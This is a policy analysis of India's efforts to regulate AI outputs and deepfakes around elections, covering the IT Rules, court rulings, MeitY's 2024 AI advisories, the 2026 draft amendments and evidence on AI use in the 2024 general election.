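# Should India's government restrict AI outputs to protect elections?

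## The law on online speech in India and the 2023 deepfake that brought AI into it

India has close to a billion registered voters, the most of any country. Since late 2023, its national government and the body that runs its elections have both tried to limit what AI systems produce and what political campaigns publish with them. Much of the concern is about deepfakes, realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they didn't. A convincing fake of a candidate that appears two days before a vote can reach millions of people before anyone corrects it. Another fear is that a government with the power to suppress political falsehoods will also use it against criticism and jokes, and will have the most reason to do so just before an election. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* (2024) described both problems as pressing for Indian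 journalists that year.

Whether the government should restrict AI outputs depends a good deal on what "restrict" means. The phrase can cover at least five measures.

| Measure | What it requires | Who could impose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission before release | An AI company gets official approval before the public can use its model | Parliament, by statute; the IT ministry only if existing law already gives it the power |
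| Limits on answers | A chatbot declines or changes its answers on some subjects, such as candidates | The IT ministry, as far as existing law covers chatbots |
| Labels | Toolmakers, platforms or users mark AI content as AI content | The IT ministry for companies; the Election Commission for parties |
| Removal after notice | A platform takes down a particular item after an order or complaint | Courts and the government for platforms; the Election Commission for parties' own posts |
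| Duties on parties | Parties and candidates disclose, withdraw or avoid AI material in campaigns | The Election Commission |

Requiring permission for a model blocks every use of it until an official agrees, though nearly all of those uses are harmless. Limits on answers leave the model available but stop it from discussing some subjects during an election, when citizens have questions. Removal affects one item after publication, so a court can at least examine the disputed item. A label leaves content up, though a wrong one can discredit a genuine recording. Duties on political parties don't restrict the general public's speech.

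### The ministry and the Election Commission

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), part of the elected government, acts under the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) and the rules that the government makes to carry it out. The most important rules here are MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, or IT Rules for short. The government made them under section 87 of the Act, so Parliament did not have to vote on them first. They have the force of law only while they stay within the Act, as WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that works on video and technology, pointed out to the ministry. MeitY also issues advisories, which are letters telling companies what it expects of them. The privacy professionals' association IAPP noted in *India's foray into regulating AI* that advisories are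 not binding rules under Indian law.

Article 324 of the Constitution puts the Election Commission of India, which is formally independent of the government, in charge of national and state elections. The Commission also issues the Model Code of Conduct, a set of standards for parties and candidates that applies from the announcement of an election until it ends. The Code is not a statute, and the Commission enforces it mainly through notices, reprimands and temporary bans on campaigning, which are far easier to use against parties and candidates than against an AI company.

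The minister who heads MeitY belongs to a party that competes in elections. If the ministry orders a platform to take down a video mocking the prime minister three weeks before polling, a contestant has removed material about itself, and voters can't easily tell whether it had a good reason. The Election Commission fields no candidates, and digital-rights groups have acted on that difference. Access Now and the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a New Delhi group that has criticised most of the ministry's measures, signed SFLC.in's *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI*, which request action against manipulated media.

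But the Commission's independence is in dispute. Under a 2023 law, the prime minister, a minister he chooses and the leader of the opposition select its members, which gives the government two of the three votes. In October 2026 the Supreme Court issued notice on an opposition plea against the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, and the revision of the voter rolls, as Choudhury reported in *Delhi protests and SIR* (2026).

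### What the Constitution permits

Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution guarantees citizens freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) lets the state impose "reasonable restrictions" on it by law, but only on these grounds: India's sovereignty and integrity, national security, good relations with other countries, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence.

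The list includes neither election integrity nor the prevention of falsehood, so a restriction meant to protect elections has to serve one of the listed purposes. A fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe is probably defamatory, and a fake speech that calls for attacks on a religious minority threatens public order. The penal code also punishes false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct made to sway a vote. But a synthetic clip that flatters a politician or exaggerates what a government has built is hard to place under any of the eight purposes, even if it misleads many voters. Restrictions must also be made "by law", and an advisory is not a law.

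The leading case on online speech is *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). Police had been arresting people for social media posts under section 66A of the IT Act, which made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages or to cause annoyance with false ones. The Supreme Court struck the section down as vague and far too broad, and held that the state cannot curtail speech merely to promote the general public interest. The judgment also settled how the government may deal with platforms, and most of the later argument about AI content starts from that part.

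### Safe harbour, the list of banned content and blocking orders

An intermediary is a service that receives, stores or transmits other people's content. The Act's definition, which Amnesty International (2026) quoted, includes internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Section 79 shields these services from liability for what their users post, a protection usually called safe harbour. This protection doesn't fit chatbots well, because a chatbot composes its own answers instead of transmitting other people's content.

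The IT Rules set the conditions for safe harbour. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven kinds of content that a platform must tell users not to post and must make reasonable efforts to keep off its service. The list includes obscenity, material harmful to children, copyright infringement, threats to national unity, and the two that matter for deepfakes, impersonation and misinformation. If a platform fails in these duties, rule 7 removes its protection. A prosecutor or plaintiff can then pursue the company over a user's post, though they would still have to prove an offence or a civil wrong. But a company that hosts billions of posts can't accept that risk on each of them, and it loses very little by deleting a doubtful one.

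The list in rule 3(1)(b) is wider than the Constitution's grounds for restricting speech in Article 19(2). Platforms must try to keep out misinformation, which as such is neither a general offence in India nor one of those grounds. MeitY has tended to describe the rule in its strongest form. In a reply to parliament, *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), the ministry stated that the rule "prohibits eleven types of content on the Indian Internet", which makes it sound as if the rule bans people from posting such content, when it requires platforms to try to keep it out.

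Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform also loses protection if it learns that content is unlawful and does not remove it quickly. Read literally, this rule could have let any complaint put that protection at risk. The Court narrowed it in *Shreya Singhal*. As Kumar (2026) explained in *Regulating Speech or Controlling It*, a platform has to act only on a court order or a valid notification from the appropriate government authority, and either must concern one of the subjects in Article 19(2).

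The government can order content blocked under section 69A. The permitted grounds are narrower than those in Article 19(2) and concern national security, foreign relations, public order and incitement to crimes connected with them. A committee examines each request, the government records its reasons in writing, and the author or platform normally gets a chance to reply. The Court upheld section 69A in 2015 largely because of these safeguards, although the government keeps the orders confidential and the person affected may never see one.

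Officials have increasingly used section 79(3)(b) as if it were a second blocking power, without going through the committee. X, Elon Musk's social network, went to the Karnataka High Court to challenge the Sahyog portal, a government website through which officials send removal notices to platforms. X argued that only section 69A allows such orders. According to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, a single judge dismissed the case in September 2025 and X appealed. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court of India, in *Union of India & Anr. versus DigiPub News India Foundation & Ors* (2026), halted that appeal and three related cases while it considers the government's request to transfer them all to the Supreme Court. The notices have continued in the meantime. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reported that officials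 were using the section to make Meta and X take down posts with little transparency or legal recourse for the people who wrote them.

### The fight over the government's fact-check unit

The courts have already dealt with one attempt, unrelated to AI, to make the government a judge of political truth online. On 6 April 2023 MeitY amended rule 3(1)(b) to cover information about the "business of the Central Government". If a fact-check unit appointed by the government identified such information as "fake, false or misleading", platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host it or risk losing their safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

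The Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* describes how the two judges who heard the case disagreed. Justice G.S. Patel found in January 2024 that the amendment let the government decide what was true about its own affairs. He wrote that "misleading" is "entirely subjective" and that platforms afraid of losing safe harbour would remove content whose legality was merely uncertain. Justice Neela Gokhale thought the challenge was premature, because it was based on fears of misuse and the rule only provided for identifying false information. In March 2024 the Supreme Court suspended the unit until a third judge could break the tie. That judge, A.S. Chandurkar, agreed with Patel on 20 September 2024, and the amendment was struck down.

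The government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case before three judges but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling, so the fact-check rule remains struck down for now. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that false content online could damage public institutions and that any regulation would need clearly defined safeguards. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta said the government did not want to suppress humour, satire or criticism. The Wire's *Apex court urges balance* reports that when the challengers asked who decides what is fake, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake".

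Any restriction on AI-made political falsehood raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide what is false. A labelling requirement mostly avoids this. Whether a computer generated a clip is a question of fact, and a regulator can ask it without deciding whether the clip's political message is true. Under the reasoning in *Kamra*, a duty to label looks considerably safer than a duty to remove whatever the ministry considers misleading.

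### The Rashmika Mandanna video

A deepfake of the film star Rashmika Mandanna brought AI into this body of law. In early November 2023, a short clip that appeared to show her stepping into a lift in a revealing outfit spread across Indian social media. ThePrint reported that the woman in the original footage was Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media personality, and that someone had put Mandanna's face over hers. A journalist exposed the fake by posting it on X beside the original. Public anger grew quickly, and the actor Amitabh Bachchan was among the film stars who called for legal action, according to Inc42's *Rashmika Mandanna's Fake Video* (2023).

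The clip harmed the two women in it and had no connection with an election. Delhi Police opened a case on 10 November for forgery, identity theft and violation of privacy, and in January 2024 arrested an engineer in his twenties from Andhra Pradesh. Police said he ran a fan page for Mandanna and wanted more followers. They did not need a new AI law to open the case or arrest him, but the arrest came more than two months after the video went viral.

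The ministry moved faster, sending an advisory to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and other large platforms on 7 November. Press accounts differ on its deadline for taking down AI fakes. IANS, in *Rashmika deepfake video*, reported 24 hours, while ThePrint reported 36. Both limits were already in the IT Rules, which gave a platform 24 hours to remove an impersonation or a morphed image after a complaint from the person shown, and 36 hours to comply with a court order or government notice. The ministry also reminded platforms of section 66D of the IT Act, which punishes cheating by impersonation with up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees.

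MeitY later summarised its November instructions for parliament in *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023). Platforms were to align their terms of use with the IT Rules, teach users what the rules forbid and act well within the time limits. They "may also" adopt technology to find violations. Prime Minister Narendra Modi publicly warned about deepfakes on 17 November, and the ministry then held two meetings with the industry.

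The ministry sent a second advisory, this time to all intermediaries, on 26 December 2023. (Some law-firm notes give another date, but the ministry's reply to the lower house of parliament, *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), confirms this one.) The new instructions were firmer. Platforms should now "identify and remove" misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes. They were to warn users about banned content at registration, at every login and whenever users uploaded or shared something, and to tell them which criminal penalties might apply. Terms of service had to state that platforms must report legal violations to the police. The ministry also asked for simple reporting tools inside apps and for measures against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.

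The two advisories added almost no new law. The banned categories, the deadlines and the loss of safe harbour were already in force, and the ministry presented the December letter as a call to comply with existing rules. In practice, though, the ministry asked for more than those rules required. The IT Rules of the time required a reminder to users about once a year, not at each login. Under *Shreya Singhal*, a platform could wait for a court or an authorised official to tell it that a post was unlawful. In the December advisory, the ministry asked platforms to find misinformation themselves and risk liability if it thought they had failed. None of the nine directions that the ministry listed for parliament made an exception for satire. The public could not read the full text at the time because the ministry declined to share it, as JURIST reported in *India government issues advisory to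 combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023).

IFF wrote to the ministry to object to its deepfake advisory. Digital Watch summarised the letter in January 2024 in *Internet Freedom Foundation raises concerns over Indian IT Ministry’s deepfake advisory*. IFF warned of arbitrary censorship, complained that the plans for deepfake regulation were unclear, and asked for extensive public consultation. It also cautioned against relying on automated systems alone to monitor content. This caution matters especially for political speech, because software that detects an altered face cannot tell a parody of a minister from an attempt to deceive voters.

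The ministry based its case on scale and speed. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, called misinformation "a deep threat to the safety and trust of users" and said that AI amplified it, as The Week reported in *Comply with IT rules* (2023). He said that the existing rules covered deepfakes comprehensively but that platforms were failing to enforce them. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the law had nothing to offer Mandanna, but it does not address IFF's complaint about arbitrary removal. It also fits poorly with his position by mid-January, when he was calling compliance uneven and promising to amend the rules within about a week.

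MeitY did not amend the IT Rules to cover AI content until February 2026, as Bar & Bench reported in *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026). Before that, it issued another advisory on 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election. In *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the ministry told companies that their AI must not threaten "the integrity of the electoral process" and asked them to get permission before releasing unreliable models.

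## The March 2024 advisory that asked AI firms to seek permission

In late February 2024 an X user posted screenshots of Google's chatbot, Gemini, answering whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had characterised his policies that way. According to Scroll, the reasons it gave included the Hindu nationalist ideology of his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and the party's crackdown on dissent. Its answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy were more guarded.

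A journalist alerted Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, to the exchange. The Wire reported that he replied on X within 12 hours, saying it involved "direct violations" of rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of the criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue. It added, in a statement published by the South China Morning Post, that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics.

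The minister's legal claim was weak. The misinformation clause of rule 3(1)(b) concerns what a user communicates "knowingly and intentionally". No user wrote Gemini's answer, and the answer only reported what some experts thought. The uneven treatment of the three politicians was a better complaint, because a chatbot that answers bluntly about one leader and evasively about others could sway voters. But neither the Act nor the Rules forbade uneven treatment. Chandrasekhar also had a stake in the matter, since by early March he was a BJP candidate for the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament.

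### What the ministry asked for on 1 March

The advisory followed about a week later. MeitY sent it to "all intermediaries / platforms" and asked them to comply at once. It did not mention Gemini, though the law firm JSA linked it to the row in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

The ministry first told companies to ensure that AI on their services did not let users post or share anything that rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act prohibits. The Rules require only reasonable efforts from a platform, and "ensure" is a much higher standard for software that writes whatever people request.

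Companies also had to ensure that their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". The ministry defined none of these terms. The law firm AZB & Partners observed in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) that neither the Act nor rule 3(1)(b) specifically lists such content as unlawful. The electoral clause therefore went beyond restating existing duties.

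The permission clause caused most of the anger. A company needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to offer an "under-testing / unreliable" model to users on the "Indian Internet". It also had to label the output as possibly wrong, and the ministry suggested doing this with a consent pop-up. The letter did not specify what a company had to submit, who would decide, how long a decision would take or how to appeal against a refusal. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, pointed out that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory that could establish whether a model was adequately tested.

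Another clause required the maker of an AI tool to add a label or a permanent identifier to synthetic text, audio and video that someone might "potentially" use as misinformation or a deepfake. Others could then use it to learn that the item was synthetic or to trace the user, the company and the "first originator". A visible label helps viewers, but an identifier that leads back to the user mainly helps the authorities, and anyone who makes anonymous parodies of ministers has reason to fear it.

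Companies also had to warn users that they could lose their accounts or be punished for unlawful posts. They were to send the ministry an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days.

### The industry's reaction and the ministers' explanations

Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, founder of the start-up Kisan AI, had been training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases, and called the news "terrible and demotivating". Bindu Reddy, chief executive of Abacus AI, wrote that companies would need approval just to deploy a small open-source model, and that the paperwork would help monopolies. Desai's case shows how poorly the permission clause fitted its purpose, since it covered a model for identifying diseased plants, which has no bearing on an election.

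Chandrasekhar responded on X on 4 March that only large platforms, not start-ups, needed permission. He described the process of permission, labels and consent as an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, added that the advisory did not apply to platforms in healthcare or agriculture. According to The Wire (2024), he also said it was not a "regulatory framework" and merely advised companies to test a model before launching it.

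A post on X could not amend the ministry's letter, which made no exception for start-ups, farming or medicine. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, also questioned the insurance argument, asking which law allowed the government to protect a platform that was otherwise breaking the law, and why start-ups should go without the protection if it was real. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary told the minister that the state had no role in a private lawsuit. Approval of an AI model is not one of the conditions for safe harbour, so a candidate defamed by an approved chatbot could still have sued.

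### The version of 15 March

The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before the status reports were due. The comparison below draws on AZB & Partners and on JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Explicit government permission before release | No permission needed |
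| Warning that output may be wrong | Required | Required |
| Form of the warning | Consent pop-up suggested | Consent pop-up or an equivalent |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | The same, plus all other laws in force |
| Bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process | Companies must not permit them | Unchanged |
| Synthetic content | Label or identifier that can reveal the tool, the user or the first originator | Label or identifier that can reveal the tool, and any user or computer that altered the item |
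| Notice to users about penalties | Required | Unchanged |
| Status report | Within 15 days | No report needed |
| Start of compliance | Immediate | Immediate |

The new text was wider in two respects. It expanded the laws that AI content must not break to include every Indian law. It also left out the exemptions the ministers had announced, so on paper it covered start-ups that Chandrasekhar had excused 11 days earlier.

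### A voter's question under each version

Suppose a voter in Pune asks a chatbot in April 2024 whether a local candidate faces criminal charges. Indian candidates must declare pending cases in a sworn affidavit, so anyone can check the answer. The chatbot replies that the candidate faces two cases and names both.

Under the 1 March version of the advisory, a chatbot's maker must first decide whether its model is "unreliable". The media-law site IPRMENTLAW (2024) noted that no AI company could guarantee accurate answers, so a careful lawyer would call the model unreliable. The company must then ask for permission, and voters can't use the chatbot until an official grants it. After release, the company must display a warning and ensure that its answers are unbiased and don't threaten the election. An answer that someone might use as misinformation should also carry an identifier, though hidden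 metadata is usually lost when a user copies plain text into a message. The company must also tell the ministry what it has done to comply.

Under the 15 March version, the company can release the chatbot without asking permission or sending a report. It must still include the warning and the identifier and comply with the electoral clause. IPRMENTLAW asked whether factual information about a political leader could threaten the electoral process, and the ministry's text contains no answer. The candidate's party might well argue that a list of criminal cases threatens it two weeks before polling. The easiest way for the company to comply is to make the chatbot refuse questions about candidates, which denies the voter a correct answer about a public record. Google announced limits on Gemini's election answers in India within days of the 1 March advisory, The Indian Express reported in *Centre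 scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching 'untested' AI*.

If the chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a candidate, both versions of the advisory cover it. Defamation law does too, although a judgment after polling day is little help to the candidate. Requiring permission before release would have prevented the error only if someone had tested the model with questions about that particular candidate among the thousands running.

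### The arguments for and against the advisory

An invented conviction is also the best example for the ministry's side. A person who makes up such a story has to spread it where the candidate's supporters can see it and reply, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to many voters in private conversations that no opponent or fact-checker sees. Chandrasekhar said that nobody releases cars or microprocessors straight from the laboratory and asked why AI should be different. Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling* also quotes him as saying that "nobody can escape accountability by apologising later". The Centre for Responsible AI gave him some independent support in *Beyond the AI advisory*. It considered the 1 March letter timely because an election was close and companies were releasing so many generative tools, though it wanted the government to consult more widely.

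India approves new car models under a statute and against published technical standards, so a manufacturer knows what to test and can contest a refusal, but MeitY cited no statutory power to license AI models. Apar Gupta, a lawyer and co-founder of IFF, publicly asked Chandrasekhar under which "legal powers or statute" he was acting. Sinha found no answer in the letter and added that "undertested" and "unreliable" had no accepted meaning in law or science, which made meaningful compliance almost impossible.

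After the minister attacked Gemini, Gupta also questioned whether a politician should control website blocking at all, rather than a transparent and autonomous body outside the ministry. The permission clause would have made the minister's conflict of interest worse. An official who can refuse a licence doesn't need to order the removal of particular answers, because a company waiting for approval will avoid answers that might annoy the government.

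Some evidence suggests that political offence worried the ministry more than error did. Krutrim, an Indian chatbot launched at about the same time, gave many inaccurate and fabricated answers. Yet it attracted much less attention than Gemini, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. This is a single comparison, and Google's size could explain part of the difference. The permission clause lasted only two weeks, too short to learn how officials would have used it.

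In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Karthik Nachiappan of the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore saw the quick withdrawal as a sign of agility. In his view, the government had returned responsibility to the companies and chosen to deal with problems as they arose, while keeping a "hammer" nearby. He has a point about the permission requirement, since repealing a statute would have taken far longer than two weeks. But the ministry was flexible mainly towards business. It dropped the two demands that burdened companies most and kept the electoral clause, which mattered most for political speech. The ministry can also introduce new demands by letter just as quickly.

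### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

Both March advisories relied on the IT Rules for intermediaries, although Gemini had generated the sentence about Modi itself rather than passing on someone else's. Lawyers and researchers disagreed about whether the Rules covered AI models. The Internet Governance Project noted that the Rules did not explicitly include them and thought a court challenge was possible. Tripathy treated OpenAI's ChatGPT as an intermediary to which the advisory applied directly.

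A company whose chatbot counts as an intermediary must follow the IT Rules but can claim safe harbour under section 79. If the chatbot isn't an intermediary, MeitY can't enforce those rules against the company, but the company can't use section 79 as a defence when the chatbot defames a candidate.

The government has not settled whether chatbots are intermediaries. On 29 July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha asked whether they were, and whether the government would issue guidelines to separate AI systems that lead users to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, by then the junior IT minister, replied that it depended on the "nature of the service provided", its functions and the applicable law, as ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported. He promised no separate guidelines. A case-by-case test is defensible, because one product may quote a news report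 in one sentence and write its own summary in the next. But Prasada did not say which functions would make a chatbot an intermediary, so chatbot makers have to guess which duties and protections they have.

### The 2026 draft that would make advisories binding

The legal force of an advisory was nearly as unclear in 2024. Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar both said that the March letter was not binding. But a month earlier, the ministry had told the upper house in a written answer (Rajya Sabha, 2024) that platforms that did not follow its December 2023 advisory would be in breach of the IT Rules. Tripathy similarly concluded that the 15 March text might not bind anyone by itself, but that a company that ignored it could breach the Rules that the text explained.

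On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed a new rule 3(4), in its draft Second Amendment to the IT Rules, to remove this doubt. The rule would require intermediaries to "comply with and give effect to" any written advisory, clarification, direction, code of practice or guideline from the ministry. Compliance would become part of the due diligence required by section 79, so a platform that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explained that platforms had until then been able to contest advisories or delay acting on them without any defined penalty.

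The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), the notice that opened the consultation, lists stronger compliance with the ministry's advisories as one of the aims. The draft includes some safeguards, requiring each direction to be in writing, name its legal basis and be consistent with the Act and the Rules. Each direction would also have to concern the implementation, interpretation or operation of existing requirements, according to The Tribune's *Union Government proposes IT Rules amendments, IFF warns of expanded executive control* (2026). These conditions would be an improvement on March 2024, when the ministry named no power to require permission and ministers used posts on X to explain the scope of its letter.

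IFF called for the draft's withdrawal and saw signs of "digital authoritarianism" in it. In a post quoted by ThePrint, the group argued that the IT Act's rule-making powers do not cover these binding instruments. It wanted the ministry to wait for the courts to decide the pending challenges to the IT Rules, and to seek any new powers through Parliament. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights legal group in New Delhi, argued that advisories and guidelines are not the "law" that Article 19(2) of the Constitution requires. Section 87(3) of the Act also requires the government to lay its rules before Parliament. Under rule 3(4), the ministry would lay one rule before Parliament and could then issue any number of binding advisories without laying them before it.

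*GNI Raises Concerns Over India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies, human-rights groups and academics, disputed the ministry's description of the draft. It argued that the changes were substantive and could expand "overbroad and untransparent" government influence over what platforms moderate. Kumar argued that rule 3(4) would lower the threshold that *Shreya Singhal* set for government demands on platforms, because a platform could lose its safe harbour for ignoring a mere advisory.

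The two advisories of 2024 are a useful test of the safeguards. A permission requirement would probably fail under rule 3(4), because no existing rule provides for one. The electoral clause might survive, since the ministry could present it as an interpretation of the ban on misinformation in rule 3(1)(b). The draft does not provide for a judge to review a direction before it takes effect, so a platform that disagreed would have to persuade a court while its protection from liability for all its users' posts was in doubt. Few companies would take that risk to defend a chatbot's answer about a politician.

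The ministry closed the consultation on 7 May after two extensions. An official told ThePrint that it had received between 4,000 and 7,000 emails and expected to issue the final rules by the end of May. It was still considering them on 22 August, when an official said it might notify the compliance rule separately from the rest of the package (Hindustan Times, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

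By November the ministry was also considering withdrawing safe harbour from social media platforms that use algorithms to rank, recommend or suppress content. The plan is at an early stage and would need Parliament's approval, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. If it became law, the threat of losing safe harbour under rule 3(4) would have little effect on those platforms, because they would already have lost it.

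Advisories can also help the people whose speech the government restricts. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 MeitY asked platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory did not cover blocking orders under section 69A. Rule 3(4) could make an advisory like this one enforceable too, which would give users a better chance of contesting a removal.

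## How AI was used and checked in the 2024 general election

India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024, with results on 4 June. MeitY had dropped its permission requirement a month before the first phase but still advised companies to label AI output. Parties and their supporters made a lot of AI material. Researchers found plenty of authorised advertising and open mockery in it, but less outright deception than they had expected.

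### What the campaigns made

A Lok Sabha candidate typically has to reach between 1.5 and 2.5 million voters, and AI made it cheap to contact that many people personally. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) reports that Shakti Singh Rathore, a BJP member in Ajmer, Rajasthan, spent $24,000 on personalised AI video messages and phone calls to reach 1.2 million people, or two cents each. It also describes how the Communist Party of India (Marxist) used an AI newsreader in West Bengal to wish voters a happy Holi. Modi used AI to translate his speeches in real time, according to *India*, a review by the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP). Dhanuraj and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for AI campaign material, about 0.3% of the $16 billion that they say parties spent on the election.

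Some parties used AI for leaders who could not campaign. The AIADMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, posted a minute-long AI video of its former leader J. Jayalalithaa. She died in 2016, so only her party could consent to the video. While Arvind Kejriwal, then Delhi's chief minister, was in jail, workers for his Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) released messages in a clone of his voice and labelled them as AI. Rathore's messages had no such label, so a voter in Ajmer could easily have thought that a politician had recorded one for her. Consent protects the politician being cloned, but voters also need a label to know that the message is AI.

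For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in India in June 2024, including influencers, political consultants and fact-checkers. They sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious and whether the portrayal is flattering. A video that replaced a dancing rapper with Modi was obviously AI-made and flattering. Another, which put two opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene where the characters lament their failures, was obviously AI-made and hostile. A speech dubbed into another language with the politician's approval is flattering, but viewers may not notice the AI. The researchers use "deepfake" only for hostile portrayals that hide the AI, such as a speech altered to include something outrageous.

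Several fakes of this last kind circulated during the campaign. One showed the film star Ranveer Singh criticising Modi. Another was a phone recording in which Swati Maliwal, an AAP member of parliament, seemed to describe an assault on her at Kejriwal's house. The invented call was more believable because she had made a real complaint about an assault there. A few days before Delhi voted, videos with cloned voices of television news anchors gave false poll numbers that put Mahabal Mishra, an AAP candidate, ahead. These videos don't fit the researchers' scheme well, because they flattered the candidate and still deceived voters.

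### Why many creators avoided deception

Several creators told Daepp and colleagues that they feared the law. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI video company, stopped making AI videos after the outcry over the Rashmika Mandanna clip. He later resumed, with a visible watermark and a public pledge of transparency. An influencer said an arrest had made him more careful about facts. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said clients would stop hiring him if they caught him doing something shady. Others saw no need to deceive. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav made an image deliberately cartoonish and thought it delivered its message just as well.

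This is some evidence, though limited, that existing law already deterred people whom the police could identify. Creators have reason to describe themselves as honest, and the makers of anonymous fakes are unlikely to give interviews. The fear also discouraged lawful speech. Jadoun at first gave up AI videos altogether, though nothing suggests that his had deceived anybody.

In the interviews, an influencer also described using ChatGPT to vary the captions of paid political posts so that fact-checkers would not notice that they came from one campaign. Labeling fake videos would not reveal this tactic. Even if every caption is true, the posts give the false impression that many people wrote them independently.

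### How much of the misinformation involved AI

Several groups tried to count AI items. Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* studied WhatsApp messages in rural India shortly before the election year. Jacob's *2024 Elections Report* (2024) analysed the election fact-checks of BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) gave a figure for Shakti, a collective of more than 50 fact-checking groups and newsrooms. DGAP searched the news for AI incidents.

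| Source | Material | Period | AI items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garimella | About 2,000 viral WhatsApp items | August to October 2023 | Fewer than 12 |
| Jacob | 258 election fact-checks by BOOM | March to May 2024 | 12 (3 deepfakes, 9 voice clones) |
| Forum on Information and Democracy | Shakti's fact-checks | 2024 election | 2% |
| DGAP | 1,536 news articles | January to June 2024 | 62 separate cases, including legitimate uses |

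Only Garimella's study looked inside private messaging. About 400 people, mostly in villages, donated data from their WhatsApp groups, and he examined by hand each item that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times". The AI items included pictures of a futuristic railway station that people passed off as a new one in Ayodhya. But he collected the data months before the campaign, his volunteers weren't representative of India, and he had no reliable way to recognise text written by AI. During the voting, he put the share of AI content at "maybe 1%", according to BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

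Fact-checkers mostly dealt with older methods of deception. Of BOOM's 258 items, 111 were old or unrelated pictures and videos that people presented as new. One of the best-known fakes of the campaign seemed to show the home minister, Amit Shah, promising to end quotas for disadvantaged castes. Someone had made it from old footage with ordinary editing software, so a rule that covers only AI would not have applied to it. Modi also spread false or misleading claims at least three times, according to Jacob, and no restriction on AI could have affected those.

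These counts probably miss some AI items, because fact-checkers choose what to examine and detection software does badly on cloned speech with music or noise behind it. But even if BOOM missed as many AI items as it caught, AI would still account for less than a tenth of its total. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a detection tool, had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months but processed 800 to 1,000. He told BOOM that good fakes in Hindi and other Indian languages took money and staff that few people had. That may change as the tools improve, so the low numbers from 2024 are a poor guide to later elections.

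The counts also give every item the same weight, regardless of how many people saw it. Personalised phone calls like those in Ajmer rarely reach fact-checkers, and none of these sources measured whether AI changed anyone's vote. In a close seat, one believable fake recording on the eve of polling could matter more than many unconvincing ones. The low counts are therefore a strong argument against making every model wait for approval, but a weaker one against a quick way to remove a particular fake.

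### The WhatsApp tip line

Only the sender and recipients can read WhatsApp's encrypted messages, so the company can't search them for deepfakes. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and publishers, worked with Meta, WhatsApp's owner, on a tip line where the public could report suspected deepfakes. ThePrint reported that the alliance's Deepfakes Analysis Unit would open the line on 25 March 2024, less than a month before the first phase of voting.

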